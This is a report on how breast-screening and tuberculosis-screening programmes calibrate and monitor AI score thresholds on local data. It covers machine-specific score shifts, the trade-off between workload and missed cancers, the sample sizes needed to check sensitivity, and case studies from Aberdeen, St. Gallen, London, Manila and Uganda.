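A screening programme can use the same software and threshold as a trial and still send a very different share of exams to its radiologists. Local validation means testing the software and its threshold on a site's own cases before relying on them. In breast screening, the X-ray machines cause most of this problem. Manufacturers process the raw images differently, so similar breasts can get quite different scores on different machines.

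### The vendor's threshold in Aberdeen

Before GEMINI, researchers in Aberdeen had tried the same program, Mia, on three years of old exams from the local screening service. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) began with the threshold that the vendor, Kheiron, had fixed in advance. At that threshold, Mia flagged 48.3% of 45,444 exams, while the service had recalled 5.0% of women. A flagged exam would get an extra review, not necessarily a recall, but no service could review half its exams again.

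The software ranked cases well, with an AUC of 0.95. Kheiron had calibrated it on several makes of machine, including an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia. But all five machines in the Aberdeen service were Hologic Selenia Dimensions, a newer model on which Kheiron had never evaluated the software.

The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 local exams, and the company calculated a new threshold of 0.2938 to replace the original 0.1117. The researchers found a second problem when they plotted the share of exams flagged each month on each machine. On four of the five machines, the share jumped at some point and stayed high. They found from the image files that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the X-ray machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly shares ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% before the upgrade and from 23.8% to 38.6% after it. The AI program had not changed, and the human first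 readers did about as well as before.

One machine got the upgrade around September 2016 and three others in 2019, so the service ran both versions for more than two years. An average over all five machines would have obscured the jump. Kheiron then set one threshold for each version, 0.2712 and 0.4319.

| | Vendor's threshold | Two local thresholds | Human first reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams flagged, of 45,444 | 21,929 (48.3%) | 5,896 (13.0%) | 2,446 (5.4%) |
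| Screen-detected cancers flagged, of 303 | 298 (98.3%) | 277 (91.4%) | 261 (86.1%) |

Calibration here removed 16,033 flags, but 21 more cancers went unflagged, which is about 760 flags removed for each cancer. That may well be worthwhile, but it trades workload against missed cancers, as any other threshold change does.

It also left the software flagging more than twice as many exams as a human reader, because Kheiron looked for the score at which sensitivity and specificity were equal on the local data. With so few cancers, a specificity of about 87% means flags on about 13% of exams. The calculation didn't include the service's capacity, so a threshold set this way can still flag more exams than the local staff can handle.

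(The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) retells this case as a live deployment in which a software upgrade pushed flags to nearly 50%. The exams were in fact old ones, and the 48% came from the vendor's original threshold. The tripling after the upgrade was a separate finding.)

### One threshold for three machines

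In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran iCAD's ProFound AI, which scores exams from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from a programme in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The programme had three models of machine, each from a different manufacturer. The researchers used the Youden index to pick one threshold for all the exams, and then one for each machine.

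| Machine | Flagged at the common threshold of 23 | Screen-detected cancers missed | Machine's own threshold | Flagged | Screen-detected cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 37 | 12.9% | 4 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 16 | 8.4% | 8 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 30 | 17.2% | 2 |
| All exams | 18.6% | 16 of 115 | – | 12.7% | 14 |

With separate thresholds, the software flagged about 1,340 fewer exams and missed two fewer cancers. Moving a threshold along a single ROC curve can't improve both, but separate thresholds did so here because the common threshold was too low for the Siemens exams and too high for the Philips ones. Lowering the Siemens threshold from 37 to 23 adds about 1,250 flags and finds 2 more cancers, while lowering the Philips threshold from 23 to 16 adds only about 200 flags and finds 4 more.

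The drop in flags is reliable, but a difference of two cancers could easily be chance. Blum and colleagues also had too few cancers to choose the thresholds on one set of exams and test them on another, so the results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new exams.

The software performed poorly on the Philips machine even with a threshold set for that machine. It missed 8 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found there, compared with 6 of 82 on the other two machines. Half of the cancers on the Philips machine scored 28 or less, while the median score on the other two was about 75. Blum and colleagues suspect that iCAD trained the software on too few images from the Philips machine, although the software is licensed for it. They suggest retraining the software or not using it on that machine.

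The rule used to pick the threshold may be part of the problem. On the Philips machine, the Youden index gave a threshold with few flags and few false alarms, where sensitivity and specificity averaged 84.6%, not far below the 87% to 88% on the other machines. An even lower threshold would probably have caught more of the missed cancers, but nobody calculated how many more flags and false alarms it would have produced.

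Separate thresholds can also confuse radiologists, because those in the programme read exams from all three machines, and a score of 20 is suspicious on a Philips image but ordinary on a Siemens one. A reader who sees the scores but doesn't know this may dismiss a real finding. Blum and colleagues concede that a single threshold may be easier to run, and that programmes could instead buy the same machine for every site.

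A programme also cannot tell from the make of its machines whether a threshold will be too high or too low. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) set thresholds for three AI systems on Swedish exams that did not match the exams they then applied them to. All three systems did better on Philips images than on GE images, unlike ProFound in St. Gallen. Applying thresholds set on Philips exams to GE exams reduced detection by 13% to 33%, depending on the system. Applying thresholds set on GE exams to Philips exams raised detection by 11% to 33% and false positives by 63% to 442%.

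Other mismatches did less damage. Thresholds set only on women in their forties, then applied to everyone, increased false positives by 130% to 232%. Taking the healthy exams from early years and the cancers from later ones roughly doubled false positives, mainly because the mix of machines and their software had changed in between. Results also differed between two regions that both used GE machines.

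### Why the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

The AUC depends only on the order of the exams' scores, so it stays the same if a new machine raises every score without changing their order, even though more exams then exceed the threshold. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* shows a small shift of this kind. The AUC was 0.93 on one make of machine and 0.92 on another, but at the same threshold, sensitivity was 90.1% on the first and 81.8% on the second.

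If only the scores have shifted, a site can correct them without knowing who has cancer. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) do this in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* by matching the scores from a batch of exams on the new machine to those from a machine where the threshold is known to work. They replace a score higher than 90% of the new machine's scores with the score that is higher than 90% of the old machine's, and do the same at every other percentile, so that the old threshold applies again.

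In tests on mammograms, 250 exams from the new machine were enough for the correction, and 500 gave stable results. On an Italian-made machine, the correction raised the Youden index from 0.30 to 0.65. On two other makes, the index hardly changed, but sensitivity and specificity returned to the intended balance.

The method holds the share of flagged exams constant, so it amounts to a fixed workload target. It assumes that exams from the new machine include about the same proportion of cancers as those from the old one, and that the software still ranks them as well. If a new clinic serves women at higher risk, the correction will lower their scores and hide the difference. If the ranking has got worse, the share of flagged exams will stay on target while more cancers fall below the threshold. Roschewitz and colleagues, several of whom worked at Kheiron, warn against using the correction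 when nobody knows why the scores have changed. They suggest waiting a few days before applying it so that someone can look for other causes.

Sites should also check how well the software ranks cases, because its ranking can be less accurate at a new site. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined 14 studies and found an average AUC of 0.89, but the expected range for a new study was 0.73 to 0.96. An AUC near the bottom of that range would rule out using the software at any threshold.

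### Eight weeks in London

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* includes a live test of Google's system in two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024. The software scored 9,266 exams soon after the women had them, but its output did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had set a separate threshold for each service, using exams from about 2016.

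| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI at the old threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| Recalled by the first reader in the same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Flagged by the AI after the adjustment | 6.7% | 10% |
| Recalled by the first reader in the same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

After about two weeks the researchers reviewed the figures. They didn't yet know which women had cancer, so they used the share of flagged exams instead. Under their plan, the software should flag at most 2 percentage points more exams than the first reader, and the predicted arbitration rate should stay below 2.5 times the rate with human readers alone. Both services far exceeded the first limit, so the researchers raised the thresholds using the new exams.

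Service 1 ended up exactly at the limit, with a gap of 2.0 points, partly because its first readers were recalling more women than before. Had they still been recalling 3.8%, the gap would have been 2.9 points. Service 2 still exceeded the limit, with a gap of 5.3 points.

The AUC was 0.98 in both the old exams and the new ones, so the threshold had failed and the ranking had not. One likely cause is familiar from Aberdeen. The Selenia Dimensions had been rare in the older exams, and even there the software flagged 10.9% of the images it produced, compared with 6.3% of those from the Lorad Selenia. Two companies' programs therefore had trouble with the same change of model. The human yardstick had moved as well, because first readers had become more specific since 2016, especially at service 2. And the rates swung so much from week to week that it was hard to tell drift from ordinary variation.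 (GEMINI also reused thresholds from older exams, with a much smaller shift.)

Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, count the discovery of the shift among the trial's achievements. That is fair, because the bad threshold did not cause any woman to be recalled. A service that had gone live on the first day would have had two weeks of extra arbitrations, and its staff might have concluded that the software was useless.

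### How many cancers a check needs

If a site tests a threshold on 100 cancers and the software flags 95, the estimated sensitivity is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 89% to 98%. At 8 cancers per 1,000 exams, the site needs 12,500 exams to collect those 100 cancers. The table gives the same figures for other sample sizes, assuming the software flags 95% of cancers each time.

| Cancers in the test | Caught | 95% confidence interval | Exams needed at 8 per 1,000 |
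|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 75% to 99.9% | 2,500 |
| 100 | 95 | 89% to 98% | 12,500 |
| 200 | 190 | 91% to 98% | 25,000 |
| 500 | 475 | 93% to 97% | 62,500 |

Even if a site measures 95% sensitivity, it needs about 200 cancers to rule out a true sensitivity below 90%. It also needs a separate set of cancers for choosing the threshold.

Aberdeen's screening data contain about 18,600 exams a year, so 100 cancers take eight months to collect. Collecting 100 for each of the five machines would take more than three years, and an upgrade to any machine would restart its count. One mobile unit in the study had only 5 cancers. The software flagged all 5, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity ran from 48% to 100%.

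The London researchers estimate that a fair comparison of software and readers in any subgroup of women takes 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or roughly 10,000 to 15,000 exams. But at the rate in their own retrospective data, 7.6 per 1,000, that many screen-detected cancers would require about 20,000 to 26,000 exams. Their exam estimate is right only if the cancer count also includes interval cancers and those found at the next screen.

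A site can avoid running the software on every exam. Schurz and colleagues took the 867 exams with cancer from one year and added 4,334 healthy ones instead of all 40,022. After they weighted the healthy exams to restore the true proportions, the accuracy estimates were very close to those from the full year. This saves computing and storage, but the site still has to identify the exams with cancer.

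The site also has to decide how long to wait for cancers to be diagnosed. In the same Swedish data, the radiologists' sensitivity was 93% counting only cancers diagnosed within 12 months, 73% within 24 months and 54% within 36. A short follow-up favours the radiologists, and a sensitivity target of 90% means very little without a stated follow-up period.

Exams with complete outcomes are several years old and may come from machines the site has since replaced or upgraded, while exams from the current machines have no outcomes yet. De Vries and colleagues had this problem after the software upgrade in Aberdeen. They had so few cancers from upgraded machines that they sent Kheiron 35 extra cancer cases, and they accepted exams as healthy without waiting three years for a clear follow-up.

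### Workload shows in weeks, missed cancers in years

The flagged share is quick to measure because every exam counts towards it. If a machine's share triples from 10% to 30%, a hundred exams are enough to show it, and one of the Aberdeen machines would do that many in a week or two. In London, service 1 had 1,358 exams before the adjustment, enough to measure its flagged share of 11.3% to within about 2 percentage points.

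Those exams would have contained about 11 cancers. If the software had flagged 10 of them, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would have run from 59% to nearly 100%. Doctors would also have needed time to confirm the cancers, and the study allowed three months for that. Interval cancers take longer to appear, up to three years in Britain, and by then the site may have new machines.

Whoever reviews a threshold after two weeks has good evidence about workload but almost none about missed cancers, which biases adjustments upward. Too many flags annoy the staff within days, so somebody raises the threshold, while a shortage of flags is mistaken for efficiency. Each increase seems reasonable on the available figures, and staff see no reason in the following weeks to lower the threshold.

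The London tolerances were both upper limits, so they would almost certainly not have caught the problem on the Philips machine in St. Gallen. The common threshold flagged only 5.0% of exams on that machine, fewer than the 8.2% that radiologists there sent to a consensus meeting, and the software missed 12 of 33 cancers.

One easy way to correct the bias is to set both a lower and an upper limit on the share of exams flagged on each machine. Another is to test every proposed threshold increase on old exams first and report the cancers missed alongside the flags avoided, as in the Aberdeen table. The old exams may come from a different machine, but a rough estimate of missed cancers is still better than none.

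A third is to watch how the software scores the cancers that readers find. Suppose the site expects it to flag 95% of them and checks after every 30 cancers, or about 3,750 exams. By chance alone, 5 or more of the 30 would fall below the threshold less than 2% of the time, so 5 is a sensible trigger for an alarm. The alarm would go off about three times in four if sensitivity had dropped to 80%, but only about one time in six if it had dropped to 90%. The check can catch a collapse like the one on the Philips machine, but it will usually miss a modest decline.

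It also works only while people still read the exams below the threshold. Once a programme filters those exams out, it can only reread a random sample. At the Norwegian rate of about one cancer per 1,000 exams scoring 1 to 7, rereading 1,000 of them would find one cancer at best. Under an arrangement like MASAI's, where one person still reads the low-scoring exams, the programme can continue the check indefinitely. This is an advantage of single reading over no reading that the workload figures don't capture.

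### A procedure for a new site or machine

The studies and recent professional guidance agree on most of the steps. The order below is close to the four phases in *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments: offline tests on local data, a limited trial, full use with an assessment of its value, and continued surveillance.

1. List every X-ray machine with its model and software version, along with the version of the AI program. British rules already oblige hospitals to keep a register of software that helps interpret X-ray images, including the current version and its installation date. The Aberdeen case is a reason to record the machines' own software as well.

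2. Collect two sets of old exams with known outcomes, as recent as the follow-up allows, with no woman in both. Choose the threshold on the first set (the tuning set) and measure sensitivity and workload on the second (the test set). The London researchers kept their sets apart in this way and took them from different periods.

3. Break the test results down by machine and software version. Few machines will have enough cancers for a useful sensitivity figure, but any machine with a few hundred exams can show whether its scores and its flagged share are out of line with the rest.

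4. Write down the tolerances before the software sees a live exam. They should include a range for the flagged share on each machine, a maximum for arbitration and a minimum for sensitivity with its follow-up period. If a tolerance refers to human readers, base it on a long-run average, since the London first readers shifted by almost a percentage point within weeks.

5. Run the software silently while people read as usual. A few weeks will settle the flagged share. A longer run, of several thousand exams, also allows the check on reader-found cancers.

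6. If the flagged share is outside its range, find out why before moving the threshold. Shifted scores call for a new threshold, whereas worse ranking calls for retraining or for leaving that machine out. Test the new threshold on exams that played no part in choosing it.

7. Repeat the silent run on any machine that gets new hardware or software, and on all of them when the AI program changes. Other triggers can be a flagged share outside its range for two periods in a row, or too many reader-found cancers below the threshold. Until the check is finished, go back to ordinary double reading for the exams concerned.

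The Royal College of Radiologists recommends silent running, which it calls shadow mode, and checks across different scanners and image-processing software. It lets each hospital decide what should trigger action. In its one example, if disagreement between AI and radiologists over collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, the department might review the affected cases and monitor the software more closely until it knows the cause. Between full audits, the College also accepts the share of scans the AI flags as abnormal as a proxy measure.

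One of its suggested audits has the same bias towards workload. In the simpler version, staff review only the X-rays that the software flagged and count how many flags were right. This measures false alarms but can't find missed cases. The more thorough version compares the software's output with all the radiologists' reports to find both, and is worth the extra effort for any system with a threshold.

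The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the College's council approved in 2026, calls for acceptance testing at each practice and for manufacturers to notify customers before installing a new version. It makes medical physicists responsible for assessing how a change of hardware or imaging protocol affects the AI. A governance group should keep minutes of the risks it accepts and define in advance when to roll a system back. Those minutes would be the natural place to record why a threshold changed and how many cancers the group expected to miss as a result.

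Sites can follow this kind of guidance only if they can change their thresholds, and often only the vendor can. De Vries and colleagues see advantages in letting users control the setting, but they doubt that many centres have the data or expertise to adjust it well. They propose national datasets and a national validation scheme instead. These may be the only option for the smallest units, because a mobile unit with 5 cancers in three years has too few to validate a threshold on its own. Sites that follow the World Health Organization's advice to calibrate tuberculosis software locally face the same shortage of confirmed cases.

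## Tuberculosis screening: how programmes in the field set thresholds

In tuberculosis screening, software scores chest X-rays, and people whose X-rays score above the threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory to test. The usual test is Xpert, a molecular test that runs on a GeneXpert machine. Each machine has a few modules, each of which tests one sample at a time, and somebody has to collect, transport and load the samples. A lower threshold creates more sputum tests, whereas in mammography it creates more readings.

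Tuberculosis programmes often have hardly anyone to read X-rays. The Nigerian state of Adamawa had two public-sector radiologists for about 4.5 million people in 2022, according to *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software* (Creswell, Vo and colleagues, 2023). In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that software could replace human readers for people aged 15 and over.

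### Why WHO won't name a score

That recommendation did not specify a threshold. In the evaluations that WHO reviewed, the accuracy of the same software at the same threshold varied substantially between settings, so WHO calls it essential to calibrate the threshold for each setting and population. People with tuberculosis found through mobile screening vans tend to have milder disease than patients who come to a clinic with a cough, and mild disease leaves fainter marks on an X-ray. Tuberculosis is also harder to see in people with HIV, and smoking and old lung disease can leave marks that resemble it. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* adds that missing a case has different ethical consequences when the person did not seek care.

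WHO's 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, sets out the method. (Computer-aided detection, or CAD, is the field's name for this software.) A programme first decides where and on whom it will use the software. It then recruits people from that population and gives everyone an X-ray and a sputum test, whatever the X-ray shows. The programme enters the scores, test results, population size, tuberculosis prevalence and price of a test into an online tool. For each possible threshold, the tool estimates the number of cases found and missed, the total cost of testing and the cost per case found, and the programme uses these estimates to choose a threshold.

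The method is expensive because it requires testing everybody. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a programme needs 138 confirmed cases. At a prevalence of 2%, that means testing 6,900 people, which costs about $90,000 at the toolkit's assumed price of $13 per test. A laboratory that runs ten tests a day, twenty days a month, would need almost three years. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the programme would have to test 27,600 people. It can instead combine 138 known cases with 138 people known to be free of the disease, but patients from a clinic's files may look much sicker than those a screening van would find.

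Choosing the threshold with the lowest cost per case found, shown in the tool's last column, can lead a programme to miss most cases. In the toolkit's fictional example, a prison service screens a population with about 3,000 cases. At a threshold of 10 out of 100, it tests nearly everybody, misses 14 cases and pays $614 per case found. At a threshold of 99, it pays $327 per case found but misses 93% of cases. As with the cost rule, the difference between neighbouring rows is a better guide. WHO acknowledges that the tool shows the cost of unnecessary tests clearly, while the cost of a missed diagnosis is "less concrete".

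WHO advises programmes to keep checking the software against human readers and sputum results after calibration, and to monitor the share of X-rays it flags. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) describes the recommended order, in which a programme chooses a sensitivity target and then finds the local threshold that meets it. Many programmes in the field instead start from the number of tests they can run.

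### Twelve products in South Africa

The two starting points can lead to very different thresholds. In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) ran 12 commercial products on the X-rays of 258 South Africans with confirmed tuberculosis and 516 without. They set each product's threshold in four ways: to catch 90% of cases, to catch 80%, to clear 70% of people without the disease, and to flag 10% of X-rays.

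The table gives two of these thresholds for five of the products. It shows CAD4TB's scores divided by 100 to put them on the same scale as the others.

| Product | Threshold for 90% sensitivity | Specificity there | Threshold for 70% specificity | Sensitivity there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit | 0.07 | 67.7% | 0.09 | 89.5% |
| Nexus | 0.48 | 67.1% | 0.54 | 88.8% |
| qXR | 0.18 | 62.3% | 0.32 | 86.8% |
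| CAD4TB | 0.03 | 55.7% | 0.12 | 81.0% |
| XrayAME | 0.02 | 36.9% | 0.13 | 68.6% |

Lunit and Nexus are about equally accurate, yet one needs a threshold of 0.07 and the other 0.48 to reach the same sensitivity. When all 12 products were set to a threshold of 0.5, the midpoint that some manufacturers recommend, sensitivity ranged from below 50% to 89.1%.

Flagging no more than 10% of X-rays requires a much higher threshold than meeting the sensitivity target. Qin and colleagues modelled this limit for 9,000 people with a prevalence of 2%, or 180 cases, and Lunit's sensitivity fell to 75.2%. Lunit still caught 80.2% of cases at a threshold of 0.5, so its threshold under the 10% limit must be above 0.5, compared with 0.07 for the sensitivity target. The published accuracy figures imply about 3,010 sputum tests and 162 cases found under the sensitivity target, against 900 tests and 135 cases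 under the 10% limit. The sensitivity target therefore requires about 80 more tests for each of the 27 extra cases. CAD4TB would need about 4,070 tests to meet the sensitivity target because it ranks these X-rays less well than Lunit does.

These figures are for people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, because the survey took sputum only from them. Qin and colleagues think sensitivity and specificity would probably both be lower in the whole population.

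A threshold from the literature can fall short of its published sensitivity, even for the same version of the same product. An earlier evaluation had found that CAD4TB version 7 reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 50 out of 100. In the South African sample, a threshold of 50 gave 64.0% sensitivity, and reaching 90% required lowering it to 3.

The same threshold can also perform differently after a software update. In preliminary results from Stop TB Partnership training slides, a threshold of 50 caught 97% of cases and saved 30% of Xpert tests with CAD4TB version 6, but caught 90% and saved 52% with version 7. A programme that updated its software and kept that threshold would have unintentionally made its screening less sensitive.

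### Thirty tests a day in Manila

The most detailed account of a programme choosing its threshold comes from Tondo, a poor and very crowded district of Manila. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières ran there with the city's health department. A truck with an X-ray machine visited neighbourhoods about three times a week and screened anyone aged 15 or over who turned up. People gave sputum if their X-ray's AI score was above the threshold or if they reported symptoms.

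Before the software arrived, radiologists on the truck had sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for a sputum test. The team ran CAD4TB version 7 on the same 641 X-rays. The 224th highest score was 27.03, so a threshold at that score would have kept the number of referrals the same. The team wanted to disturb the staff as little as possible. It also hoped to match the radiologists' sensitivity, but an equal number of referrals ensures that only if the software ranks X-rays as well as the radiologists do. The team started with a slightly lower threshold of 25 in late October 2022 as a precaution.

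The laboratory could take 30 software referrals a day and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. In the first two weeks it referred 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold from 25 to 28. The 37.5% came from only 88 people, of whom the software referred 33, about three more than the limit allowed. That difference could easily have been chance, although the older X-rays had also suggested that a threshold of 25 would exceed the limit.

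The threshold stayed at 28 for nearly eight months, with referrals safely below the laboratory's limit. The team then compared test results by score and found that 1.5% of tests were positive among people scoring 28 to 31, compared with 3.5% among those scoring 32 to 35. In July 2023 it raised the threshold to 32. The laboratory could have kept running the extra tests, but this time the team chose to save them. The project had also bought two more GeneXpert machines and hired two technicians by then, so the limit was not fixed.

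The counts below come from people who had scored 28 or more.

| Threshold raised | Tests saved | Cases missed | Tests saved per case missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 28 to 32 | 402 | 7 | 57 |
| From 32 to 40 | 561 | 19 | 30 |
| From 40 to 50 | 401 | 23 | 17 |
| From 50 to 60 | 215 | 39 | 6 |

Raising the threshold from 28 to the manufacturer's recommended 60 would have saved 1,579 tests but missed 88 of 340 cases (25.9%), which the team considered unacceptable. The table also shows that 32 was a reasonable threshold, because going higher would have missed about twice as many cases per test saved. The seven missed cases for the step from 28 to 32 are probably an overestimate, because people with symptoms would still have been tested. Nobody knows how many cases scored below 28, because the project tested few people in that range.

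After the change, the share of screened people with a positive test fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. Missing seven cases in 340 would cause a much smaller drop. But referrals also fell further than expected, to 24.7% instead of about 27%, so the truck may have been visiting healthier neighbourhoods by then. Chance could also explain part of the drop.

Carnimeo and colleagues interviewed ten health workers and five managers and officials between January and April 2023, when the threshold was 28. Interviewees repeatedly mentioned the laboratory's limits. Staff worried about the number of tests and also about slow results, because many people in Tondo move for work and might be gone before a positive result came back. One worker rated their confidence in the software at 70 out of 100 because it had cleared X-rays where "we can clearly see that there is something there".

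Staff at first resisted making the screening less sensitive, but changed their minds when they saw the positive tests broken down by score. Being able to adjust the threshold also made them trust the software more. Some said missed cases were tolerable because a person with tuberculosis would stay ill and come back. That argument is weak because people in the area move away and some cases have no symptoms to prompt a return. A national survey in 2016 found no symptoms in 26% of cases. The interviews also came from inside the project, and several of the researchers worked for the organisations that ran it, so the interviews may leave out the project's critics.

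### Choosing without a calibration study

Creswell and colleagues, who had used or supported this software in many countries, describe the early choice of thresholds as "diverse and unstructured". Their article is based on the experience of people who ran programmes, not a questionnaire survey, so it can't show how common each approach was. They consider WHO's calibration studies generally impractical because a study takes time and money, delays the use of the software, and goes out of date when the programme changes its product, its version or the population it screens.

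Some programmes ran the software alongside human readers for a short time and tested everyone flagged by either. If none of the people flagged only by the readers had tuberculosis, the threshold was low enough for the software to catch every case the readers caught. This check is cheap and sensible, but it can't reveal cases that both missed.

Programme staff also liked being able to raise the threshold where laboratories were short of capacity and lower it elsewhere in the same campaign. Creswell and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage of software, because a human reader would find it harder to change standards from one town to the next. It also means that two people with identical X-rays may get different screening results depending on which laboratory is nearby.

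A guide from the Stop TB Partnership, an organisation that supports tuberculosis programmes, lists four strategies for choosing a threshold. The most rigorous is a full study using WHO's toolkit. The least rigorous, "set and forget", is to take a threshold from the manufacturer or the literature and leave it unchanged. The guide does not generally recommend this approach.

Researchers at Google and the Partnership developed iterative calibration, which falls between these two. A programme starts with a rough threshold and a target, such as a given sensitivity or share of tests saved. It gives sputum tests to a sample of the people it screens, adjusts the threshold, and repeats this with a new sample, pooling the results each time. If the target is a sensitivity, some of those tests must go to people with low scores. The programme can use the software from the first day and still learn something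 about the cases below the threshold.

The fourth strategy, reactive adjustment, changes the threshold without such a sample. Staff lower it by 0.05 to 0.1 if many people with low scores turn out to have tuberculosis, and raise it if too few tests are positive. They learn about missed cases only from people who had a test for another reason, such as a cough, or whose X-ray a radiologist had read. The strategy therefore has the same upward bias as threshold reviews in mammography. Manila's method was close to reactive adjustment, with the important addition of a table of cases lost at each score.

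A manufacturer's threshold can be a reasonable choice. *Comparing tuberculosis symptom screening to chest X-ray with artificial intelligence* reports that, in a campaign in rural Nigeria, qXR at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 identified almost as many cases as testing everybody with any symptom, using less than half as many tests. But that comparison gives little indication of whether 0.4 or 0.6 would have been better.

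### The people nobody tested

*Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, in a large Philippine project, raising qXR's threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the share of Xpert tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9% and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. If one in twenty of the people eligible for a test had tuberculosis, the higher threshold would save about 61 more tests for each additional case missed. If one in ten had it, the higher threshold would save about 30.

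Chen and colleagues warn that these figures are only estimates, because most people the software cleared never had a sputum test. Any cases among them were not counted, so the true share of missed cases at the lower threshold was probably higher than 4.4%. The extra misses between scores of 0.5 and 0.68 are easier to count, provided that most people in that range gave sputum.

A Ugandan study shows how much the untested people can matter. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025), teams screened 52,835 people in tents near clinics, markets and bus stops. They began with the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 for qXR and lowered it in two steps to 0.1, because they had spare tests and wanted the data. Even so, 83% of people scored below 0.1 and gave no sputum.

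To estimate sensitivity, Sung and colleagues had to assume how many of those people would have tested positive. Their main assumption was 0.1%, based on another Ugandan study that had tested everybody. Under that assumption, a threshold of 0.5 caught 79.1% of cases and a threshold of 0.1 caught 89.9%. If the true figure was 0.3%, the national prevalence, those thresholds caught only 65.6% and 74.5%. A difference of two cases per thousand untested people therefore changes the estimated sensitivity at 0.1 by 15 percentage points. As in mammography, only testing a random sample of people below the threshold could establish the true figure.

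Specificity barely changed with the assumption. The extra tests between the two thresholds are also well documented, and the share that were positive fell quickly as scores dropped. One test in four was positive among people scoring 0.9 or more, compared with one in 40 between 0.4 and 0.59 and one in 127 between 0.1 and 0.2.

(A sputum test can also miss cases. Chen and colleagues cite a study of people living with tuberculosis patients in which a single routine Xpert test found only 7 of 23 cases. Sensitivity measured against a single test may therefore look better than it is.)

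### Different thresholds for different groups

The same score can mean a different risk in different people. In the Ugandan data, 1.2% of men tested positive, compared with 0.3% of women. People over 40 were no more likely to have tuberculosis than younger people, but were almost three times as likely to score 0.1 or more, probably because of other lung conditions. Sung and colleagues therefore estimated the score at which each group had a given chance of testing positive.

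| Group | Score at a 1% chance | Score at a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.44 | 0.89 |

At a 2% chance, one test in 50 is positive. The cost rule requires setting every group's threshold at the same risk. If tests are scarce, it makes little sense to give one to an older woman with a 1% risk while refusing one to a young man with a 2% risk.

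The gain from separate thresholds was small. The four thresholds in the right-hand column had a sensitivity of 76.9%, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold of 0.65 with the same specificity (96.1%). They found 19 more of every 1,000 cases with no more tests on healthy people, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). With the lower thresholds in the middle column, the gain was 1.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Separate thresholds by age alone did no better than a single one. Even the small gain may be overstated, because Sung and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same people.

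A harder objection is that raising the threshold for older women from 0.65 to 0.89 is unfair, because the programme misses more of the tuberculosis among them in order to find more among everyone else. Women may already be worse off under a single threshold. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which CAD4TB detected 98% of cases in men and 88% in women, though the size and direction of this gap vary between products and places. A calibration study cannot determine whether a programme should aim for equal sensitivity, which would mean lowering the threshold for women in that setting, or for each test to have the same chance of finding a case, which might mean raising it.

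Separate thresholds also need many more confirmed cases. By WHO's figures, four groups would need 138 cases each, or 552 in total, and at a prevalence of 2% the programme would have to test about 27,600 people to find them. The Ugandan teams screened more than 29,000 women and found 93 cases, so the evidence for the two thresholds for women is weak. Some characteristics are also hard to establish in the field. In the South African sample, 19% of people had no known HIV status.

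The case for separate thresholds is stronger for people who have had tuberculosis before, because old scars can look like active disease. At a threshold of 0.5 in the South African data, qXR correctly cleared 87.3% of people without active disease who had never had tuberculosis, but only 37.3% of those who had. To catch 90% of cases, it needed a threshold of 0.14 for people with no history of tuberculosis and 0.34 for former patients. Even at 0.34, it would have sent two thirds of the former patients without active disease for a sputum test. A higher threshold would spare more of them but miss more relapses. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the new X-ray with an old one or taking the person's history into account, which would directly address qXR's difficulty in ranking former patients with active disease above those without it.

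In a Zambian study, a fixed threshold caught 82% of tuberculosis cases among people with HIV and correctly cleared 65% of those without tuberculosis, compared with 90% and 72% among people without HIV. Lowering the threshold for people with HIV would catch more cases but reduce specificity, which is already low. Some people with both HIV and tuberculosis have X-rays that look normal, and no useful threshold will find them. Chen and colleagues advise that a low score should never delay a sputum test that a doctor would otherwise order.

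## Case reports: a bank and a child-welfare agency

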